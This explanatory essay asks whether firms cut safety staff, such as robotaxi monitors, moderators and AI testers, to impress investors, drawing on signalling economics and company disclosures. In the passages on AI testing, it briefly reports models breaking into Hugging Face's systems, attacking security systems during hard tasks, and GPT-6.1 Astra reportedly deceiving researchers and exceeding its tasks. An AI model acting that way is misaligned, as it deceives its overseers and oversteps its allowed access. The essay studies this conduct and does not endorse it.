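# Safety staff cuts as a signal of progress to investors

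## What safety staff do and why removing them can look like progress

Safety staff watch an automated system or its users to catch failures and prevent harm. A robotaxi company puts safety monitors in its self-driving taxis. A social platform has trust and safety teams, which write and enforce rules against abuse, fraud and illegal content. An AI company has evaluation staff, who test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour before and after release.

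All of these people cost money, and companies sometimes decide to do without them. Outsiders may see this as a saving, a loss of protection, or even an achievement. For example, Transport Topics (2026) reported that Tesla's shares rose by as much as 4% on 22 January 2026 after its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced robotaxi drives in Austin "with no safety monitor in the car". It is harder to say whether companies ever cut safety staff in the hope of such a reaction, and the answer depends first on what the staff were doing.

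### Three jobs

A safety monitor rides in a self-driving vehicle, ready to intervene, and one who sits in the driver's seat is called a safety driver. The work of Uber's test drivers in Tempe, Arizona, is unusually well documented because one of their cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018 and the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the whole operation. Drivers began each shift by inspecting the car, its sensors, its cameras and the button that switches off the automation. On the road, they followed a fixed route with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and tapped a tablet to mark anything odd, such as the car reacting wrongly. Company rules allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a break after four and a half.

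The hard part of a safety driver's job is deciding when to take over. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers in China. Some employers told drivers to hold back so that engineers could see what the car would do next, while others wanted them to take over at the first doubt. Each software update changed how the car behaved, so drivers had to learn its new limits in traffic. Twenty-four of the 26 said that supervising took much more attention than driving.

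In Tempe, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber's design left the response to the driver, who was looking down at a phone. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. Uber had relied on the driver to compensate for this kind of flaw in its software.

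Trust and safety is a wider field, which its professional body, the TSPA, describes as developing and enforcing the policies that define acceptable behaviour and content online. Much of the daily work is moderation. For *Unveiling*, a union-supported study, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed eleven TikTok workers in London. One started with a target of 1,000 videos a day. This later became 172 an hour, or about 21 seconds each, mostly watched at double speed and with accuracy above 90%. Colleagues in the same department identify underage users and help people at risk of suicide. Moderators in India work at nearly the same pace, about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025).

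Moderators are meant to catch a filter's mistakes, especially on posts that can only be judged in context, but they miss many of these mistakes. Tania Chatterjee, who led the Indian study, watched moderators over shared screens as they picked the items they could settle quickly and left the complicated ones. As a result, harmful posts stayed up and innocent ones came down. The number of moderators is therefore only a rough measure of how much protection a platform has.

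Evaluation staff do something closer to laboratory work. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025) describes the job at Anthropic, an AI company, though it is a recruitment post and therefore cheerful. Staff first work out what it would mean for a model to be dangerous in a field such as biology or hacking, and which abilities it would need. They then design tests for those abilities, build sealed-off computing environments to run them in, and write software that gets the best possible performance out of the model, since anything less would understate the danger.

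OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows what this work looks like on a real model. Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so they assembled 20 serious flaws from more recent disclosures. Astra did well on those too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Another test checked whether models would attack the surrounding security systems when their assigned task was very hard. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs with its usual safeguards off, and Astra in none. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. These testers are there so that a model's makers know whether it can do serious harm or is inclined to.

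### A visible cost and an invisible benefit

Uber employed 254 vehicle operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe for a fleet of 40 cars, more than six operators per car. In nearby Phoenix, another company, Transdev, advertised for a self-driving vehicle operator at US$20 an hour, the NZ Herald reported. At that rate, on full-time hours, Uber's Tempe operators would have cost a little over $10 million a year. This is a rough estimate because it uses Transdev's wage, but a company's own finance department could easily calculate the exact figure. Passers-by can also see the operator through the car window.

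Wages are a visible cost because they appear in a budget next to a headcount, even when they are small for the company. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that outsourced Meta moderators in Ghana earned a base wage of £65 a month, while Meta made $62 billion in annual net profit.

The benefit of safety work does not appear as a line in the accounts. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism noted that users are spared murder and abuse on their timelines because somebody else saw the post and took it down. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) quotes Charlotte Willner, who runs the TSPA, as saying that "nobody is supposed to see you" in this work.

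Vehicles are a partial exception because a takeover leaves a record, and Uber's drivers could press an icon labelled "Critical" after a hazardous one. But the log records only the intervention, not the crash that might have followed, and it stays inside the company. Takeovers also can't simply be counted as prevented accidents, because some may be unnecessary. Of the drivers Chu and colleagues interviewed, 21 preferred to take control in a risky moment even if the car might be right, and one intended to keep overruling the car even after being wrong many times. To measure the benefit, someone has to estimate what the car would have done alone.

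Even the employer may not know whether a safety monitor is paying attention, and a distracted one costs the same as an attentive one. Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers but rarely checked the footage. The driver in the Tempe crash had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of that driver before the crash.

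The value of safety work often becomes clear only after protection has failed. X, the social network, cut ties with an outside vendor that detected child sexual abuse material and said it would use its own technology. Platformer noted that NBC later found hundreds of posts an hour advertising such material. The timing suggests that the change of vendor was the cause but does not prove it. At OpenAI, models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not know until a week later. It then added more monitoring, Fortune (2026) reported.

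An exception is when testers stop a release, because the public can then see what they caught. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Even then, investors see the unreleased product as one more cost and can only guess at the harm avoided.

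### Why an empty seat means more than a saving

People usually see job cuts as a way to save money. When a company takes the safety driver out of a robotaxi, they may also conclude that the robotaxi works, because automation is meant to operate without people. Chu and colleagues call a fully automated vehicle without human intervention the desired future of the field. *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* describes an older notion of the robotaxi, in which somebody turns it on in the morning and it runs solo until it goes back to be cleaned. People who hold that notion see a safety monitor in the car as a sign that the engineering is unfinished.

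Press coverage also treats removing safety staff as progress. In November 2026 Uber, the car maker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro began testing without safety drivers near San Francisco. GeekRadar put the empty seat in its headline, *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026), and Faisal (2026), in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*, called the step the last major milestone before paying riders. The driverless tests followed nearly a year of supervised testing on public roads, trials on a closed course in Las Vegas, and a state permit in May. But the empty seat would look the same if the companies had skipped those steps.

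Cutting safety staff is a weaker sign of progress outside vehicles. A platform can present a smaller moderation team as proof that its software now catches bad posts, though users can check that claim against their own feeds. Cuts to evaluation staff are harder to present as progress. OpenAI imposed stricter safeguards on Astra because the model was more capable than its predecessors, so progress in the technology created more work for testers. An AI company that lets testers go would have to argue that software or other teams now do the testing, which is different from claiming that the technology has matured. Before looking at any particular case, it is therefore more plausible that robotaxi companies cut safety staff to signal progress to investors than that AI companies do.

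### The hypothesis and three claims it resembles

The hypothesis is that managers make some cuts to safety staff, or make them earlier than they otherwise would, because they expect investors to see the cuts as a sign that the technology has matured. It concerns motive and timing. A company may bring a cut forward to suit an investor meeting even if its cars are ready, or may cut before they are ready for reasons unrelated to investors. Three weaker claims sound similar, but each could be true even if the hypothesis is false.

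One alternative explanation is that companies cut safety staff to reduce costs. In September and October 2017, Uber went from two people in each test car to one. It told the NTSB that the change let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the second person's note-taking simple enough for the driver to do. This explanation doesn't depend on impressing investors. Evidence that the cut was a signal would have to include some sign that the company cared how it looked to them.

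A separate claim is that safety staff cuts do harm. The Tempe crash came about five months after Uber removed the second operator, and investigators concluded that the removal had increased the demands on the driver and taken away a layer of redundancy. That is strong evidence about the cut's consequences but not about its motive, because a cut made to save money can kill people and one made for show can turn out to be harmless.

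Investors may also welcome safety staff cuts simply because a smaller payroll leaves more profit. For a cut to signal progress, they have to treat it as news about the technology. If an equal saving in the accounts department would have pleased them just as much, they were responding only to the lower payroll.

Safety staff cuts may also be aimed at audiences other than investors. Platformer attributes much of the retreat from content moderation to pressure from conservative politicians in the United States.

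### Five things that can happen to a post

"We no longer have safety monitors" can describe several different events, and they differ a great deal in how much oversight is left.

- Ended: nobody does the work any more. When Uber removed the second person from its test cars, the driver inherited the note-taking, but the second pair of eyes on the road was gone. Uber restored the post when it resumed testing in December 2018.
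- Relocated: the work goes on out of sight. In January 2026 the Tesla robotaxis without monitors had a supervising car driving behind them, according to Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* (2026). (By August the Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported.)
- Reassigned: the person stays with the company and does something else. TikTok moved a London moderator from videos in his own language to live streams, and later to live streams in English, as Gebrekidan recounts.
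- Outsourced: a contractor's employees do the work. The videos that this moderator left behind went to outside firms, many of them in Portugal, so a single closure produced a reassignment and an outsourcing together.
- Automated: software does the work. Another London moderator described TikTok's use of AI as a failed attempt to replace people, with graphic videos getting through. That is one employee's view, but it shows why "automated" should mean that the software does the job and not just that the company has installed it.

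Anyone judging a cut can ask four questions in order. First, could a company with unready technology have made the same cut just as easily? If so, the cut does not show that the technology is ready. Second, which posts were cut, and where did the work go? Third, were investors the audience, and did the news change what they paid for a stake in the company? Fourth, was there evidence before the staff left that the system was safe without them? These questions need adapting for content moderation and AI companies, where observers can't check whether safety staff are present by looking inside a vehicle. Two further questions are what a board, an investor or a regulator could require before the next cut, and how many cuts the investor explanation accounts for.

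## When a cut pays as a signal and when the signal can be trusted

A company whose cars aren't ready may remove its safety drivers as readily as one whose cars work, depending on how much each would lose by doing so. Economists worked out the general rule by studying how employers choose between job applicants.

### Spence's condition

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) described an employer who can't see how productive an applicant will be and has to judge by visible attributes. Some of these, such as age, are fixed. Spence used the term "signals" for those that applicants can change by spending money or effort, such as education. Education can work as a signal even if applicants don't think of it as one, as long as employers pay more for it.

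Spence's example has two groups of workers, a less productive group worth 1 each to the employer and a more productive group worth 2 each. Education does not change what they are worth, but getting an amount y of it takes money and effort worth y for the less productive group and only y/2 for the more productive group. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker ends up with 2 − y\* with the education and 1 without it, and so skips it if y\* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y\*/2 with the education, and so gets it if y\* is below 2. Any y\* between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, and the employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is confirmed once each new hire's productivity becomes clear.

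The sorting works only because education is harder for one group than for the other. If it were equally hard for both, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence adds that a signal can be useful for only some types of job, since how hard it is to acquire may depend on one ability and not on others. Similarly, an empty seat on a fixed route in dry weather may be good evidence about driving that route in those conditions, but not about driving in snow.

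Removing a safety monitor saves wages but raises the risk of a crash that the monitor would have prevented. The cut can be an informative signal only because this risk is greater for a company whose cars are not ready.

### A company deciding about its monitors

A small model shows how large the difference in risk has to be. A company removes its monitors if

G + s > p × L

Here G is what the company gains if investors believe its technology is mature, and s is the wages it saves. p is the chance that removing the monitors leads to a serious failure, and L is the loss the company itself would then bear, including compensation, a suspended permit and a lower valuation. All four cover the full period for which the monitors would otherwise have stayed.

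Suppose G is $500 million, s is $10 million and L is $2 billion. For a company with mature technology, p is 2%, so its expected loss is $40 million, far less than the $510 million it would gain by removing its monitors. For a company with immature technology, p is 40%, so its expected loss is $800 million, which exceeds the gain. Only the mature company removes its monitors, so investors are right to take the removal as a sign of maturity.

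The managers might instead count only the failures that would happen before the next funding round, when new investors put in money and agree a price for the company. For the immature company, p then drops to 10% because most of its failures would come later. Its expected loss falls to $200 million, so it removes its monitors too.

| Company | Failures that managers count | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Gain from removal | Removes monitors? |
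|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | All | 2% | $40m | $510m | Yes |
| Immature | All | 40% | $800m | $510m | No |
| Mature | Before the next funding round | At most 2% | At most $40m | $510m | Yes |
| Immature | Before the next funding round | 10% | $200m | $510m | Yes |

When both kinds of company make the cut, investors learn nothing from it. Sensible investors would notice this and reward the cut less, but the smaller reward may still be enough to persuade an immature company to make it. Suppose half of all companies are mature. A company without monitors is then worth, on average, $250 million more than one that investors know to be immature. Adding the $10 million saved in wages brings the immature company's gain to $260 million, which is more than its expected loss of $200 million.

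If only a fifth of companies are mature, the immature ones can't all profit by removing their monitors too, because the reward would drop to $100 million. Out of a hundred companies, the 20 mature ones and about 33 of the 80 immature ones would remove their monitors. The reward would then be $190 million, and the other companies would gain nothing by doing the same. A company that had removed its monitor would have a 38% chance of having mature technology, up from 20%, so the removal would be weak evidence of maturity.

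Investors are slow to learn from experience that they were wrong. In Spence's model, the employer eventually learns how productive each worker is, but investors may see no serious failure even at a company that is not ready. If immature companies have a 40% risk of a serious failure over a given period, six in ten get through it without one. An investor who initially put the chance that a company is mature at 50% should raise it to only 62% after a period without a serious failure.

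The model also shows when a company makes a cut because of investors. Without G, a company would remove its monitors only if p were below 0.5%, the point at which the wages saved equal the expected loss. With G, it would remove them at any p up to 25.5%. A company between those two figures, such as the mature company at 2%, makes the cut only because of what investors will conclude. So a cut can be a truthful signal even if the company would not yet have made it without investors watching. If driverless operation brings other gains, such as a larger fleet for the same staff, both ends of the range rise. With $90 million of those gains, the range runs from 5% to 30%, and the mature company would remove its monitors for business reasons alone. Blaming investors for a cut therefore requires an estimate of these other gains.

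Besides a short horizon, a large G or a small L can let immature companies copy the cut. If G is above $790 million, the immature company removes its monitors even when its managers count every failure. At a company worth $100 billion, a share price rise of less than 1% is worth that much. L may be small because a company can't lose more than it is worth, and a start-up nearly out of money has little left to lose.

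A company can also lower p without improving its technology. It can take staff out of only a few cars, choose easy streets, or send a supervising car behind, as Tesla did in January 2026. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which is about how AI companies signal good intentions, uses "fakeability" to mean how easily somebody can send a signal without doing what it stands for. It also discusses how perverse incentives can shift a signal's meaning. The empty seat is vulnerable to this because the more investors pay for it, the easier it is for companies with immature technology to afford it.

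### The harm that L leaves out

L covers only what the company loses. Suppose a serious failure also does $3 billion of harm to other people, which the company never has to pay for. The expected total loss from the immature company's decision is then $2 billion, but managers who look no further than the next funding round count only $200 million.

Even the mature company's cut looks worse on this count. Its expected total loss is $100 million, while its benefits are $10 million in saved wages and whatever driverless operation is worth to passengers. G adds little to these benefits, because most of it is money that investors would otherwise have put into something else. It benefits society only to the extent that capital goes to better companies. Autor's *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* explains that the social value of information may not be worth the cost of disclosing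 it. In Spence's model, signalling can leave even the more productive workers worse off. If y\* is 1.9, a more productive worker is left with 1.05 after paying for education. In a workforce split evenly between the two groups, everyone would have earned 1.5 if nobody had signalled.

How much harm L leaves out varies by field. A robotaxi crash has an identifiable victim and usually an identifiable company. An abusive post mostly hurts users, and the platform may lose little. A dangerous AI model could do more damage than its maker is worth. Where a company bears only a small part of the harm, p × L may be so low that nearly any company could afford the cut, so investors should infer very little from it. Liability rules that raise L would make such cuts rarer and more informative.

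### Why managers hurry even when investors know it

Shrewd investors will not necessarily put a stop to cuts made for show. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers can have a reason to put on a show even when it fools nobody.

In Stein's model, investors judge a company by its current earnings, because high earnings today tend to mean high earnings later. Managers can raise today's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for instance by spending less on looking after clients, and investors can't see how much they do this. Managers care about the long run but also about today's share price, because they may be about to sell shares, need to issue new ones, or fear a takeover.

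If investors know that managers typically inflate earnings by $10 million, they subtract $10 million from whatever a company reports. When an honest manager reports $50 million, investors assume the company earned $40 million and undervalue it. Every manager therefore inflates, and companies give up future earnings to do so, even though investors correct for it accurately. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers didn't inflate and investors didn't subtract, but once investors stopped subtracting, each manager would gain by inflating again.

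The mathematics gives the size of the sacrifice. Managers keep borrowing from the future until the last extra dollar today costs next year's earnings

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here r is the return that investors require, π is the fraction of their shares that managers sell at today's price, and α is how strongly today's earnings affect investors' forecasts. If r is 10%, managers who sell no shares will give up at most $1.10 next year for a dollar today, which is the efficient amount. If they sell a tenth of their shares and α is 0.2, they will give up to $1.47.

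The date on which a robotaxi company removes its safety monitors can play the same role as earnings. Investors see the date but not how much the company rushed to meet it. Suppose they believe that companies generally remove monitors six months too early. If one company removes them in January, investors infer that its cars will be ready in July. If a second company's cars will also be ready in July and it keeps its monitors until then, investors infer that its cars won't be ready until the following January. The second company loses some or all of G by waiting, although its technology is just as good and its passengers are safer.

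Stein's argument applies most directly to cuts that outsiders can't see, because it requires that investors be unable to separate the spending from ordinary running costs. The wages of moderators and model testers usually meet this condition, but spending on something like a new factory does not. When a company removes the safety monitor from a car, investors can see that the monitor is gone but not whether the company acted too soon.

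Companies with little cash are the most tempted to cut safety staff as a signal, because they will soon need to sell new shares. Stein expected start-ups to feel less pressure over earnings, since investors can learn little from current earnings about a product that may not exist yet. But those investors still need some evidence of progress, and a first driverless ride may be the best news they get all year. The pressure Stein describes would then be to reach milestones.

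The economist Michael Jensen thought stock market pressure was healthy because it stops managers from wasting money. Spending on safety staff can also be wasteful, if they have nothing left to catch. Jensen also pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments, and concluded that managers have no reason to invest too little. Stein replied that investors would welcome each new project even if managers were investing too little, as long as they approved only outstanding ones. By the same logic, a rise in the share price when a company hires more safety staff would not show that companies employ enough of them.

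Stein describes one suggestive case, that of Analog Devices, a chip maker that invested in young technology firms. It could leave those firms' running losses out of its income statement until 1985, when a change in accounting standards forced it to include them. Its new investments in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research budget kept growing. The accounting change had not made the young firms less promising. But this is only one company, and it may have had other reasons to pull back.

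### What ordinary firms do under pressure

Research on ordinary companies gives some idea of how readily managers cut this sort of spending to satisfy investors. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and interviewed another 20. Among survey respondents at listed companies, 79.9% agreed that if their company seemed likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter, it might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% agreed that it might delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 7.9% would alter accounting assumptions. Software and biotechnology executives were more likely than the rest to say their company might cut spending (90%) or delay a project (72%).

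Another question described a project that would return 16% at a company whose capital cost 12%. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' forecast of $1.90 a share, and at 59% if the project would reduce earnings to $1.80. Their reasons resemble Stein's argument. Sixty per cent agreed that missing a target might lead outsiders to suspect previously unknown problems. Graham and colleagues suggest that investors expect most firms to be able to "find the money", so missing a target by even a cent or two looks like a bad sign.

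Only about one in ten of the executives invited to take the survey responded, and their answers concern hypothetical cases. The questions did not cover safety; the closest item was maintenance. They also concerned cuts that a company would make quietly to improve a number, whereas a robotaxi company announces that its cars no longer carry safety staff. The survey is therefore good evidence that executives will give up long-term value for investors' good opinion, but not that investors admire the cut itself.

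In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied what happens to workers when firms are under pressure to meet analysts' forecasts. They combined companies' accounts with injury records from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. The data included more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Caskey and Ozel focused on firms that met forecasts exactly or beat them by no more than two cents a share, since these were the most likely to have strained to meet them. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 employees at those firms and 3.69 at the others. In their own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), they put the difference at roughly 12%.

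At the firms that only just met forecasts, injuries were more common where employees produced more and where discretionary spending had fallen unusually far. Caskey and Ozel used discretionary spending as a stand-in because companies don't report safety spending separately. The link between injuries and forecasts was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in insurance, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In all three cases the company bears more of the cost of an injury, so the weaker link is what the model predicts for a higher L.

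These records cover injuries to employees, not the public. For harm to outsiders, UCLA Anderson Review cites *Meet, beat, and pollute* (Thomas, Yao and colleagues, 2022), which found that US firms released about 15% more toxic material when their earnings were close to forecasts than when a miss or a beat was too large to manage. Neither result is directly about signalling, because the firms wanted investors to see the earnings but had good reason to hide the injuries and the pollution.

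A company may also cut safety simply because it is short of money, whatever investors think. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied 43,721 yearly injury records from 25,380 US workplaces, belonging to 2,251 firms, between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debts rose by 22 percentage points of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries in the following year were higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Since bad management could cause both debt and injuries, Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

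- In 2004 a temporary tax break let US companies bring home foreign profits cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit dried up, which hurt firms whose loans happened to fall due.
- Throughout the 2000s swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses.

In each case more cash meant fewer injuries. The estimates imply that a rise of one standard deviation in cash flow lowers the injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil comparison rests on only 19 companies, and the injury rates of the two groups in the credit crisis comparison were moving differently before the crisis. Still, three unrelated events would be unlikely to show the same pattern by chance. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) adds that workplaces became more dangerous when companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors pressed them to cut costs.

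However, more money does not always make work safer. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries in US metal mines rose when metal prices did, probably because the output lost to safety work was then worth more. Injuries fell when a mine's cash flow rose without that incentive to produce more. A thriving company may therefore cut safety staff to expand faster rather than to improve its image.

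Financial pressure and signalling are hard to tell apart. A company about to raise money is often short of it, and Stein's argument also predicts that companies will be most hasty just before they sell new shares. Publicity is the best clue to the motive for a cut. A company that only needs the savings gains nothing by advertising which posts it has cut, and saving $10 million in wages would not rescue a company that burns through hundreds of millions. A company that heavily publicises a small saving therefore probably has another motive.

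### Keeping staff as a signal

Companies can also use safety spending to impress outsiders. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examines how governments and AI companies can make their intentions believable. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender backs down. A company can create one in four ways: tie its hands by publicly promising to test its models, take on a sunk cost by funding testing facilities, pay for continuing verification in instalments, or accept costs that shrink over time, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

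A robotaxi company could commit itself by promising to keep its monitors until its cars reach a published safety level. If it broke the promise, anyone could point to the breach. Employing a lot of safety staff is a much weaker signal. It fails Spence's condition because $10 million in wages costs a careful company as much as a careless one. A careless company could hire model testers, put them on its website and ignore what they find.

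Safety staff are a better signal if they can stop a release. Suppose a blocked release costs an AI company $300 million, and independent-minded testers would block an unsound model half the time and a sound one 5% of the time. Including $10 million in wages, the expected cost of giving testers this power is $160 million for a company with an unsound model and $25 million for a company with a sound one. If a reputation for care is worth $100 million, only the company with the sound model will do it. OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore stronger evidence of serious testing than the size of its testing staff would be, though a single refusal doesn't prove that the testers would prevail next time.

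CSET warns that signals can be noisy, that audiences may misinterpret them, and that openness can conflict with privacy and security. Safety monitors are a noisy signal, for example, because a company may keep them out of caution or because its cars don't work, and someone watching from the street can't tell which.

An investor who intends to hold the shares for years gains nothing lasting from a false belief that the technology is mature, so G can be left out of the decision. For that investor, monitors are worth paying for as long as p × L exceeds s. In the example, this holds until the risk falls below 0.5%, or below 5% if driverless operation brings the extra $90 million. At the immature company, monitors who cost $10 million would prevent an expected loss of $800 million.

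Investors who buy in at the funding round have the most reason to care. The immature company had a 40% chance of a serious failure overall, including a 10% chance before the round. If it reaches the round without one and doesn't refill the safety jobs it cut, the chance of a later failure is one in three. The new investors are buying into a company with an expected loss of about $667 million, which the managers left out of their calculation.

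Some owners appear to take safety into account. Cohn and Wardlaw found that firm value was 6.1% lower when the previous year's injury rate was one standard deviation higher, though they caution that poor management could explain both. UCLA Anderson Review describes research in which workplace safety improved over the two years after private-equity firms took public companies private. The companies no longer had quarterly forecasts to meet, and their new owners expected future buyers to examine the safety record.

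Investors should reward a company for keeping safety staff when it can show that the staff still catch serious failures, or that it has given them the power to delay a launch and has accepted the delays. They should be most willing to do so when failures would appear long after a cut and rivals could make the same cut at little expense without having made the same progress. But if attentive monitors have gone a long time without needing to correct the cars, in the conditions where the cars will later run without them, investors have little reason to keep paying for monitors.

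## How to count what was cut and where the work went

A company that removes the safety monitors from its cars may still employ as many people to look after those cars as before. To find out, an outsider has to compare the same job before and after the cut, and job titles are a poor guide. Early in 2026 a US senator asked seven self-driving companies about their remote assistance staff, who help driverless vehicles from elsewhere. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) calls the people who do this for Aurora's trucks "remote assistance specialists", while Zoox called its own "TeleGuidance tacticians". Motional replied that it did not use remote assistance operators, but described agents in Las Vegas who approve or suggest a path when a car needs guidance.

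### The counting procedure

The count should start with a plain description of a function, such as "sees that the car is about to hit something and brakes" or "tells a stuck car how to get round roadworks". It should then include everyone who does that job before and after the cut, including contractors' employees.

Both counts need to use the same unit, either people employed or people on duty at one time. Filling one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or at least 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. So comparing everyone Uber employed as an operator in Tempe with the few remote assistants on duty at a driverless company would greatly exaggerate the cut.

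Staff numbers mean little until divided by workload, such as the hours vehicles spend on the road, the posts moderators review, or the models an AI company releases. If a fleet doubles and its remote assistance team stays the same size, staffing per car halves without any layoffs. The number of models released is the roughest of these measures because a more capable model may need far more testing than its predecessor.

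The last step is to record whether each post was ended, relocated, reassigned, outsourced or automated. One post often splits among several of these. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes research at George Washington University in which some of a taxi driver's tasks spread across several roles, others merge into a new job, and the automated system creates further jobs. When a safety driver leaves a robotaxi, software takes over the emergency braking, a remote assistant may advise on a blocked lane, and a field crew collects a car that won't move. Aurora kept some of its former vehicle operators by retraining them as remote assistance specialists, but they are no longer in the vehicle to brake.

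Some of the work also shifts to people the company never paid. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a passenger who fell asleep on the way home from a birthday party and next remembered Los Angeles firefighters opening the door. A taxi driver would have woken the passenger. The firefighters' time won't appear in any company's staffing figures.

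### Where the numbers come from

No single record covers all four steps, and most records come from the company that made the cut.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings and earnings calls | Total employees, sometimes a staffing ratio | They may omit contractors, and managers choose which ratio to give |
| Platform transparency reports | Numbers of moderators and of posts removed | "Moderator" can cover different jobs at different companies |
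| Replies to legislators | Duties, locations, shifts | The company decides what to withhold |
| Court papers | Internal figures, sometimes under oath | They cover only the people and dates in dispute |
| Job listings | Duties, pay, the contractor's name | A listing may replace someone who left, or attract nobody |

Pony.ai's *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) shows how company headcounts can mislead. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors that it expected partners to pay for nearly half of its new vehicles in 2026, and that partners could also take on ground operations, maintenance and charging. The people who look after those cars could then be on a partner's payroll, and Pony.ai's own headcount would understate the staff needed per car.

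Percentages can be as misleading as headcounts. Motional told the senator that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. The cars have probably become better at getting round obstacles, but the share could also have fallen because they started requesting remote help with other things. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the total number of requests per mile, which Motional did not give.

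Regulators sometimes have better records than the public. Nuro wrote that California's motor vehicle department reviews every remote assistant based in the state and adds them to the company's permits. The department should therefore be able to count them, although it would miss anyone working from another state.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote on 3 February 2026 to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven replied, and his office published the findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). None of the companies would say how often their staff intervene. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate and said he was working on legislation.

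The most useful numbers are in Waymo's letter of 17 February, which reported over 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time. Roughly half the agents were in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half were in the Philippines, where Waymo supervises them together with outside vendors. None of the other six companies used remote staff overseas. Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of operators to vehicles, calling it confidential, but dividing 3,000 by 70 gives about 43 vehicles per agent.

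That figure makes the staffing look thinner than it is, because many of the 3,000 vehicles are parked at any moment. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week. Assuming they average 15 miles an hour, they spend about 267,000 hours a week driving. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or one agent for every 23 moving cars. A higher average speed would mean fewer cars per agent. Keeping 70 people on duty at all times also takes about 300 employees, before allowing for holidays.

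The 70 agents don't all do the same job. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) includes in that number the US team that handles collisions and emergency responders. Other agents do tasks ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. Waymo's agents wait in a pool and take the next request from any vehicle, rather than monitoring the cars. Zoox wrote that its tacticians monitor the fleet as well as answering requests, so a ratio of cars to staff at Zoox would count staff who do a different job.

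Waymo said it did not publish the number of requests because its cars ask for help even when they can proceed with confidence, and they resolve most questions before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to a raw count, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that altered the vehicle's driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, even though it would leave out the requests that the cars resolved alone.

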